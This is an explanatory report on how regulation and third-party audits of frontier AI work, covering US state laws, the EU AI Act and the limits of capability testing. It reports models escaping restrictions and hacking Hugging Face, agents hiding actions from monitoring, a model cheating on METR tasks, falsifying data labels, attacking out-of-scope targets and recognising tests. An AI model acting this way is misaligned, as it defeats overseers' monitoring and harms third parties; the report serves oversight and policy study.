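# What regulation and third-party audits can and cannot do to slow or steer frontier AI

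## What are regulation and audits supposed to change?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. A small number of companies, called developers, build them, and regulation places legal duties on those companies. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks a developer's safety claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, using information that the public cannot see.

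Regulation and third-party audits of frontier AI are both new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, found that twelve companies published or updated a safety framework during 2025. A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of that practice into law. On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House document. They pledged in it to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

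### How a frontier model comes to exist

Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Because training depends on these chips, a government can intervene by controlling access to them, or it can require notice of any run that uses more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, an early plan by a British group that tests models for deception, adds that auditors could review the design of a run before it starts, perhaps using tests of smaller models of the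 same type. This is the earliest point at which outsiders can intervene, but they also have the least evidence then because the model does not exist yet and cannot be tested.

After pre-training, developers refine the model, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the others. They alternate this with rounds of testing. Recent gains in capability have come more from this stage, and from extra computation when the model is used, than from making models larger. Outsiders had almost no role in this stage until late 2026. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, the non-profit evaluator METR, will study alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Boise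 State Public Radio reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that some researchers immediately called the access too narrow.

The next stage, internal deployment, is easy to overlook. It is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) describe how an internal model can differ from the product customers see. Staff may use versions that comply with any request, and the model may have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. They call internal deployment "upstream" of release because a company that uses its best model for AI research is already shaping the next one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that governance of this stage "appears absent".

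But outsiders can inspect a developer's internal systems. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In such an assessment, outsiders work within the company with access close to an employee's.

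Most outside testing has happened at release, with evaluators typically receiving a nearly finished model through an external interface shortly before launch. Release is an appealing point to regulate because it has a date and a product attached, and a government can forbid it. But *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that outside evaluators need to work inside the developer. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models escaped their restrictions during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A test of the final version before public launch could not have prevented that. After release, developers go on updating their systems, and a regulator can demand incident reports or order a withdrawal, but it cannot withdraw a model whose weights anyone has been free to download.

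### Five tools

The mildest tool is a disclosure duty, which requires the developer to publish its safety framework, summarise its tests or report serious incidents. Those who read the disclosures decide how to respond. Audits go further because someone other than the developer examines the evidence, but neither tool prevents anything by itself.

Stopping power is the legal authority to prevent or halt training, internal use or release. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supported disclosure laws in 2025 but argued in June 2026 that they were no longer enough. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory third-party testing of models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. The proposal, which is based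 on the Federal Aviation Administration, would apply this power to releases and leave training and internal use largely outside it.

Liability works through the courts after harm has occurred. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, provided that a court can trace the harm to the company and the company can afford the damages. In November 2026, for example, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Prohibition rules out a whole class of systems or research in advance. An agency with the power to stop a particular system must first decide that the system is too dangerous, whereas a prohibition requires no case-by-case decision.

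These tools can support or undermine each other. An audit can give a court evidence that a company took reasonable care but, as Apollo Research warned in its early plan, it can also protect a negligent company from liability.

Companies and journalists also use the words evaluation, verification and audit loosely. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for measuring companies as well as models, and reserves verification for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for training computation. An audit may use both, but it reaches a conclusion about whether claims are true and whether practice meets a standard. Suppose a test shows that a model can break into a corporate network. That is an evaluation result, and nobody has yet done anything wrong. Checking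 that the developer monitors every internal copy of the model, as it says it does, is verification. An auditor would use both findings to judge whether the monitoring is adequate for a model with that skill, which requires a written definition of adequate. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit.

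### The chain that has to hold

For any of this to alter what a developer does, five things have to happen in order.

1. A rule covers the risky activity. One American federal bill of 2025 would have given regulators no means of enforcement against a system that its developer never released, Kwon and Casper found, whatever that system could do.
2. Someone detects the problem. Products in public use generate complaints and press coverage, while internal systems generate nothing that an outsider can see. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so even a tester with full permission may miss a dangerous capability.
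3. The finding reaches someone with power. Charnock and colleagues set out the possible destinations, which run from a senior employee responsible for safety, through the board, to a government body. Having no procedure at all is also on their list.
4. That person acts. Auditors could make only non-binding recommendations when Apollo Research drew up its early plan, and the developer decided what to do with them.
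5. The developer changes course. It repairs a safeguard, retrains the model, postpones a release or cancels a run. New paperwork for the same plan does not count.

If any one of these fails, the trajectory of AI development doesn't change. Even an excellent test has no effect on what gets built if nobody acts on the result.

Requiring all five links to hold is stricter than it looks. If each link held four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These numbers are only illustrative, and real links probably fail together. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer grants the access, receives the report and chooses the response, so nearly every link depends on the company's willingness. Voluntary schemes should therefore work best on willing companies, which need them least.

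A pilot review at OpenAI illustrates the chain. METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits, each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August 2026. No law required the review, so OpenAI's invitation took the place of the first link. Among other flaws, the two groups found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions out of the company's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI then told the groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The first four links therefore held, but the only evidence for the fifth is OpenAI's own statement.

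Anticipation is the one way around the chain. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer that expects independent review may invest in safeguards earlier, before anyone has found anything. That seems right, but a company has little reason to prepare for an inspection if it knows that nobody will act on the result, so anticipation depends on the company believing that the later links will work.

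### Slowing, steering and the missing comparison

Slowing frontier AI means delaying more capable systems, while steering it means changing which systems developers build or what safeguards those systems have. The OpenAI pilot was an example of steering, because patching a monitoring system improves the safeguards around a model without necessarily changing the model's schedule.

Advocates of outside evaluation want different things from it. AI companies and the Trump administration have promoted it as a way to advance safely without slowing development. Amodei, in an essay of 12 September 2026, urged the industry to slow the pace of capability gains and proposed embedded evaluators to make the slowdown verifiable. Even in his plan, the evaluators would only measure a slowdown that the companies had chosen or agreed to, not cause it.

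Audits by themselves could either slow frontier AI development or speed it up. Apollo Research's early plan lists "buying time" among the benefits, since an audit might delay a release or the start of a training run. But Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to make investors and customers more confident, and the extra money for developers would tend to speed up progress. A delayed release is also weak evidence of slower development, because the developer may use the withheld model internally to write code for its successor.

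A measure slowed or steered development only if development would have gone differently without it. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. This was steering, but risk management was still largely voluntary and the companies made the judgement themselves, so a regulator could take credit only for what they would not have done unprompted. OpenAI's outside assessors of November 2026 are hard to attribute to any one cause, because the Hugging Face break-in, a public promise by its chief executive and the White House document all came first, and California's lawsuit came in the same week.

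Not knowing what would have happened without a rule can also hide its successes. If a company quietly drops a risky training run because it expects trouble from a regulator, there may be no record of the decision. The available evidence tends to be indirect, such as whether the developer had announced a different plan or whether companies not covered by the rule made the same change.

### Four positions

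The people who argue about these measures mostly disagree about which link is weakest, and about whether strengthening it is worth the price.

Brundage and colleagues see detection as the problem, because outsiders cannot judge a developer from what it chooses to publish and companies should not assess themselves. They want trust to rest on assessments by independent experts with deep access, under government oversight and alongside regulation. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on every frontier company to embed such evaluators and forbids payment that depends on their findings.

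Others accept the audits but doubt that anyone will act on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new arrangements "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions. Amodei's proposal would back audits with a government power to block releases. The forum post *evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool* argues more generally that testing is much less useful alone than when combined with commitments, penalties or reputation.

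An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, takes a harsher view in *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, arguing that audits without binding rules do harm. The adviser says these audits draw effort away from regulation, make companies falsely appear to be under independent scrutiny, and leave the public to prove that a system is dangerous when the developer should have to prove that it is safe.

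The last position is opposition to the rules themselves. Regulators often lack the information to make good choices about a complicated technology, so regulation can be "both ineffective and burdensome". Amodei concedes this even while asking for more regulation. An analysis in Lawfare adds that many bills treat AI as static, with definitions that may not fit future models, and warns against hurdles for smaller companies that are far from the frontier.

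## What do the current rules require?

Most frontier AI laws require a developer to publish a description of how it manages catastrophic risk and to follow it. In the United States, only Illinois requires an outside audit, and its audits begin in 2028. The European Commission can make a developer withdraw a model from the European market, but no US state agency has a comparable power. The table shows the law as of the start of December 2026. It gives training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform.

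| Measure | Who it covers | Stage it reaches | Outside audit? | Who may stop a model | Largest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with the fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Release, plus reports on internal use | No | No agency | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors, not developers | None directly | No | No agency | Loss of official designation (SB 813) | Criteria due 1 May 2027, registry work 1 December 2027 |
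| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Release, plus internal use | No | No agency | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Release, plus internal use | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No agency | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models on the EU market | Not by statute, but the Commission may evaluate a model | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025, fines 2 August 2026 |
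| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | As under the Act | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | European Commission, under the Act | None of its own | 2025 |
| US executive order of 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Before release | No | No one | None | 2026 |
| White House Accord | Six signatory companies | Company-wide controls | Promised, but unenforceable | No one | None | 29 September 2026 |

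### The Californian template

New York and Illinois followed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). A year before signing it, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a shutdown mechanism, and would have made their liability for harm clearer. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that offered transparency in place of regulatory control.

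The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, and a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each release, but the clause on fines mentions only large ones.

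A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including the capabilities it treats as dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its protection of model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. Another topic is the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The developer must describe its approach to this, but that approach can involve very little outside testing.

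With each new model, the developer must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may publish the summary on launch day, and no official has to read or approve it before customers start using the model. The law therefore creates a record of the release decision but gives no one outside the company a say in it.

SB 53 applies to internal deployment. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so outside researchers cannot check them.

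SB 53 requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The only category that requires no injury or damage is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

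An event like the Hugging Face break-in can fall outside the duty if nobody is hurt, the damage stays below $1 billion and the models do not deceive their developer in the way the statute describes.

Some of this narrowness came late in the drafting. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists amendments that limited several kinds of incident to those causing actual harm, excused misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million. A California Assembly committee analysed an earlier version that would also have required audits, but only from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits.

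### Who has to hire an auditor

Illinois legislators added the audit that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the yearly audit as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) also points to detailed rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and on publication of the report. Auditors must have access to all necessary materials and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality requirements (DLA Piper, 2026).

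Developers had some influence on these terms. The Daily Herald reported that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others by clarifying who may audit, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. The rest of the Act largely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Carahsoft, a technology reseller that summarised the Act for its customers, gives the deadline as 72 hours and the fines as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

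California has instead begun to regulate AI auditors before anyone has to hire one. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills. AB 1405, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists as Chapter 178 of that year's statutes, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 tells the Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. These bodies may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

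The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any company to engage one of these bodies. A developer may still want to, because if someone sues over harm from its model, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is relevant to the case, though not conclusive. The clause does not mention what the auditor found, but a plaintiff's lawyer would presumably raise it. The verifiers must also report every year to the agency and the Legislature on their methods, funding and governance, but they need not include their findings about any developer.

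On 18 September Newsom signed an executive order to speed this up. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria, eight months before SB 813's deadline, and until 1 December 2027 to complete key work on the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order binds only state agencies. It asks them to study a shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch", but does not require any company to build one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

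### Following a framework and having a good one

How much an audit can achieve depends on the standard the auditor applies. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. In an adequacy audit, the auditor judges whether the framework itself is good enough to keep the risk acceptably low.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to spend two days testing whether each new model can help someone make a biological weapon, and to add stronger filters to any model that scores above 60%. If a model scores 58%, the developer has no duty to add the filters, so a compliance auditor checks the test logs, confirms the score and passes the developer. An adequacy auditor asks whether two days is long enough to find out what the model can do, why the threshold is 60% and whether the filters would stop a determined user. The same developer could fail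 on all three points.

Illinois SB 315 requires an audit of whether the developer meets the Act's framework requirements, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor can object if a required topic is missing or if staff ignore a promised procedure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting risk processes to demonstrating that they operate as intended. This improves on self-reporting, but the developer still decides what its risk processes are meant to do.

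Compliance audits can still uncover serious problems. For example, a developer may sincerely believe that it monitors all its internal agents, and an auditor with access to the logs could show that it doesn't. But the auditor can only check the developer against what it has promised. One missing log proves a breach if the framework commits the company to logging every action of every agent, but almost nothing would prove a breach of a commitment to "proportionate" monitoring. SB 53 makes this problem worse in one way. It fines companies that break their own frameworks, so every precise promise adds legal risk, and a cautious lawyer would advise a developer to promise less.

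The company may also change the framework. SB 53 requires the developer to review it every year and, after any material modification, to publish the new text with a justification within 30 days. For example, a framework might commit a company to suspend internal use of any model that can run large research projects by itself until outsiders have tested the safeguards. If a new model turned out to have this ability, the company could suspend it, or keep using it and risk a fine. It could also raise the threshold, publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, and keep using the model. An auditor who then compared the company's conduct with the new text would find no violation.

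A company that breaks its framework and then rewrites it has still committed a violation, and knowingly giving a false justification for the change would be another. Journalists and employees can compare the two versions. But SB 53 sets no standard for the justification, and no official has the power to reject the change. Because a company can wait up to 30 days to publish a change, outsiders may also struggle to establish which version applied on a given day.

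Legislators had a reason to leave companies this freedom. Testing methods age quickly, and a framework that couldn't be amended would soon force developers to run obsolete tests. An adequacy audit also needs a standard from outside the company, and Krywko found that none existed yet. Without one, the auditor would replace the developer's opinion with their own, which may be an improvement but is hard to defend in court.

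### Europe and Washington

European law comes closer to requiring adequate safeguards because it obliges developers to reduce the risk itself. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A developer could follow its own framework fully and still break Article 55 if its safeguards were too weak. The Act makes the European Commission responsible for judging whether the safeguards are strong enough.

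The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories write a safety framework, report to the Commission's AI Office on each model, and bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Signing is optional, but a company that declines must still meet the Act's requirements and demonstrate compliance some other way.

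The Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. They apply to models on the European market, so a developer that trains a model and uses it only inside an American office can largely avoid them.

The US federal government has relied on AI developers to cooperate voluntarily. The 2026 executive order provides for review of models before deployment, but only if the developer volunteers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It has no legal force, so if a signatory dismissed its auditor, any consequences would have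 to come from customers, investors or the president.

State law may give such promises slightly more weight than the Accord does. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that publicly claimed to have an independent auditor for such risks when it had none could arguably be breaking the law. It could still drop an auditor and say so without breaking the law.

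### What a fine costs

A developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $4.6 million an hour. For that developer, the largest fines under SB 53 and the EU AI Act compare as follows.

- SB 53: $1 million ÷ $40 billion = 0.0025% of yearly revenue, or about 13 minutes of income.
- EU AI Act: 3% × $40 billion = $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of income.

The maximum European fine is 1,200 times the Californian one. Even the $10 million fine in the earlier version of SB 53 would have equaled little more than two hours of this developer's revenue, and Illinois's $3 million maximum for a repeat violation equals about 39 minutes.

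Both figures are maximum fines. California's applies per violation, so fines for several breaches could add up, but the statute does not specify how to count violations, and it does not increase the fine for each day a breach continues. The attorney general would need to prove 1,200 violations, each serious enough for the maximum, to match the European figure. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate to the gravity and duration of the breach, and it might never impose the full 3%.

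A fine at a flat cap also takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest companies it covers. For a developer with just over $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, 80 times the share for the $40 billion developer.

It is more useful to compare the fine with the cost of complying. If following its framework delayed the larger developer's next model by a month and cost it 1% of that month's revenue, the developer would give up about $33 million to avoid a fine of at most $1 million. If the fine were the only consideration, it would do better to violate the framework, and better still to rewrite it and pay no fine.

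Besides fines, companies consider that a court case can expose internal documents, frighten customers and help other plaintiffs. But only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the laws in Illinois and New York expressly rule out private suits, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on how willing one elected official in each state is to pursue a case. A $1.2 billion fine, by contrast, would matter to the company's finance department even if it seemed unlikely.

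### The case for disclosure first

Defenders of SB 53 would say that these comparisons judge it by the wrong aim. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work and waiting may leave the public exposed. Because developers hold much of the relevant expertise, the state first lets them design their own safeguards and makes them disclose the evidence, which it can then use to write better rules. The report calls SB 53 a first step and asks California to strengthen its system of evaluation. Two contributors have since moved to AI companies, which is relevant but does not refute the argument. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who sat on the advisory group, is at OpenAI.

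Disclosure law also changes the legal standing of a company's promises. Frameworks began as voluntary documents, and a company that ignored its own mainly risked embarrassment. SB 53 adds a modest legal obligation by prohibiting large developers from departing from their frameworks or misleading the public about whether they comply.

Whistleblower protections may matter more than the fines, because employees can see internal systems that regulators cannot. Under SB 53, staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks may report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a senior colleague with power to act. Developers may not retaliate against these staff or use contracts to silence them. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have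 dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with directors every quarter.

These protections vary by state. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and California's special protection covers only staff whose jobs involve these risks. An engineer on another team who discovered such a risk would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

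The claim about evidence is harder to assess because most of the evidence is not public. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, and the emergency office will publish only anonymous, aggregated information about incidents, starting in January 2027. Ziosi and her co-authors say that government bodies can verify what companies claim, but SB 53 itself gives the emergency office reports and no right to inspect a developer's systems. The law's definition of an incident can also miss events like the public hackings that led Newsom to issue his September order. California did learn from those hackings within a year, but it is unclear how much the law's reporting system helped.

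### California's proposed next step

In his order, Newsom asked state agencies and outside experts what a stronger law should contain, and he released their recommendations on 18 November 2026. The central recommendation, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), is that the state should set minimum standards that every large developer must meet. Auditors could then compare a company with a public standard, and a company could no longer pass by lowering its own standards.

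California's proposal would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reported that state-licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that officials might assign auditors instead of letting companies choose them. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days.

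The plan would also let officials order a shutdown, effective immediately, if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The developer could then ask a court to suspend the order. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it once the danger had passed.

Even without an emergency, developers would also report every quarter how they divide their computing power, and the state could cap the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, considers this cap the most valuable part of the plan. He advocates for it, but warns that companies could relabel the work and continue unless the law defines AI research carefully.

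None of this was law as of 7 December 2026, when legislators were due back in Sacramento. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. When he welcomed the report, he also mentioned standards and independent verification but, as Wiblin points out, not the cap on AI research. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, when the first Illinois audits are due.

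## What can tests show about a frontier model?

Tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than at showing that it can't. This technical limit would remain even if the verifiers California proposes to license were honest and skilled and developers cooperated fully.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

When a model completes a task, the tester has a lower bound on its capability. A failed attempt doesn't give an upper bound, because someone else might get more out of the same model with better prompts, better tools or further training, which evaluators call elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes this limit in a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley.

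A test can greatly understate a model's abilities if the model is given poor tools. CyberSecEval 2 is a set of tests that includes finding and exploiting flaws in software. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, at first exploited only 5% of one common type of flaw. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% over several attempts. An auditor who honestly reported the 5% would have understated the model's success rate by a factor of 14.

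Newer models may need less of this help because developers train them to use tools and work through long tasks. Barnett and Thiergart raise this possibility but call it very uncertain. Even if the gap has shrunk, evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have reached the limit of a model's abilities.

A low score therefore supports a claim of safety only if certain assumptions hold. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists them. For the developer that spends two days testing whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, a low score is reassuring if the testers thought of every way the model could help, if a model that fails the test tasks would also fail to help make a real weapon, and if the testers drew out the model's full ability. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a dangerous model could get a low score.

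They want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, have outside experts review the justifications, and halt development where the justifications are inadequate. That would give auditors useful work even where no test can settle the question. But they also say many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, so a regulator who applied the proposal strictly could halt much of frontier development.

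Forecasts of dangerous abilities are even weaker. Many safety frameworks rely on a precursor, a lesser ability that should appear before the dangerous one. If tests find no precursor, the developer keeps training until the next round of tests. This works only if the precursor comes first and the gap between the two abilities is longer than the interval between tests. Nobody can guarantee either, and a single improvement in training could produce both abilities at once.

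A bad forecast does less damage when the risk is human misuse, because the developer can test the finished model and decline to release it. But a model that acts against its developer's intentions could cause harm during training or internal use, before anyone runs the final tests.

### Three scores for one model

Even a lower bound depends on what the tester counts as success. METR, which took part in the OpenAI pilot, measures the length of the software tasks a model can handle, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this does not measure how long the model can run.

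In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some runs, for example, the model accessed hidden information about the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

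| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time human work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

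It's hard to say how to score an attempt in which a model cheats. The model may have been able to solve the task properly, so counting the attempt as a failure could understate its ability. Counting it as a success mixes skill at software tasks with skill at finding flaws in a test, although an auditor worried about cyberattacks would want to know about the second skill too. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

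METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, and that it fell short of the highest level of risk for self-improving AI in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion seems reasonable, but METR's own test contributed little to it.

### What 300 clean runs prove

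Auditors can also estimate how often a model misbehaves by repeating a test many times. Suppose an auditor runs a model 300 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, this would still happen about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The auditor can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates.

A model that completes 300 test runs without a failure could have a true failure rate of zero, but the rate could also plausibly be as high as 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. A quick way to estimate this upper limit is to divide three by the number of clean runs. To rule out a rate above one failure in a million uses, an auditor would need about three million clean runs.

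Some tests are cheap enough to repeat on roughly this scale. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI released with the model on 3 September, includes results from Apollo Research. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the instructions explained the harm that false labels would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. By the same rule, the failure rate in that version of the task is probably below 150 in a million.

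These calculations hold only if the runs are independent and real use resembles the test. The second condition is often the bigger problem, as another result in the same document shows. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be switched on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

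An auditor who ran the exercise 300 times using only the clearer instructions would have had about a 30% chance of seeing no attack (0.996³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30). Yet the same model attacked in roughly one run in eight under slightly vaguer instructions, and real users often give vague instructions. More runs with the clearer instructions would have made the estimate for them more precise, but would not have shown how the model behaves under vaguer ones.

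### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently in testing than in use because it can recognise when someone is testing it, an ability called evaluation awareness. Researchers usually measure this by counting how often the model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They can also show a model records of tests and real work and ask which is which.

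Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for clues that a model could use to recognize a test. They built a simulated version of a real coding tool and used it to test four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which newer models have since replaced. On ordinary coding jobs, the models could barely tell the simulation from real work. The best was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

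But when the task gave the models an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research, they could still recognize it as a test. A more realistic test environment may not fix this. Many of the dangers that auditors care about arise in high-stakes work that developers probably don't yet give to models, so the task itself is suspicious. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but warned that they might miss a model that would sabotage research only when it was confident of not being caught.

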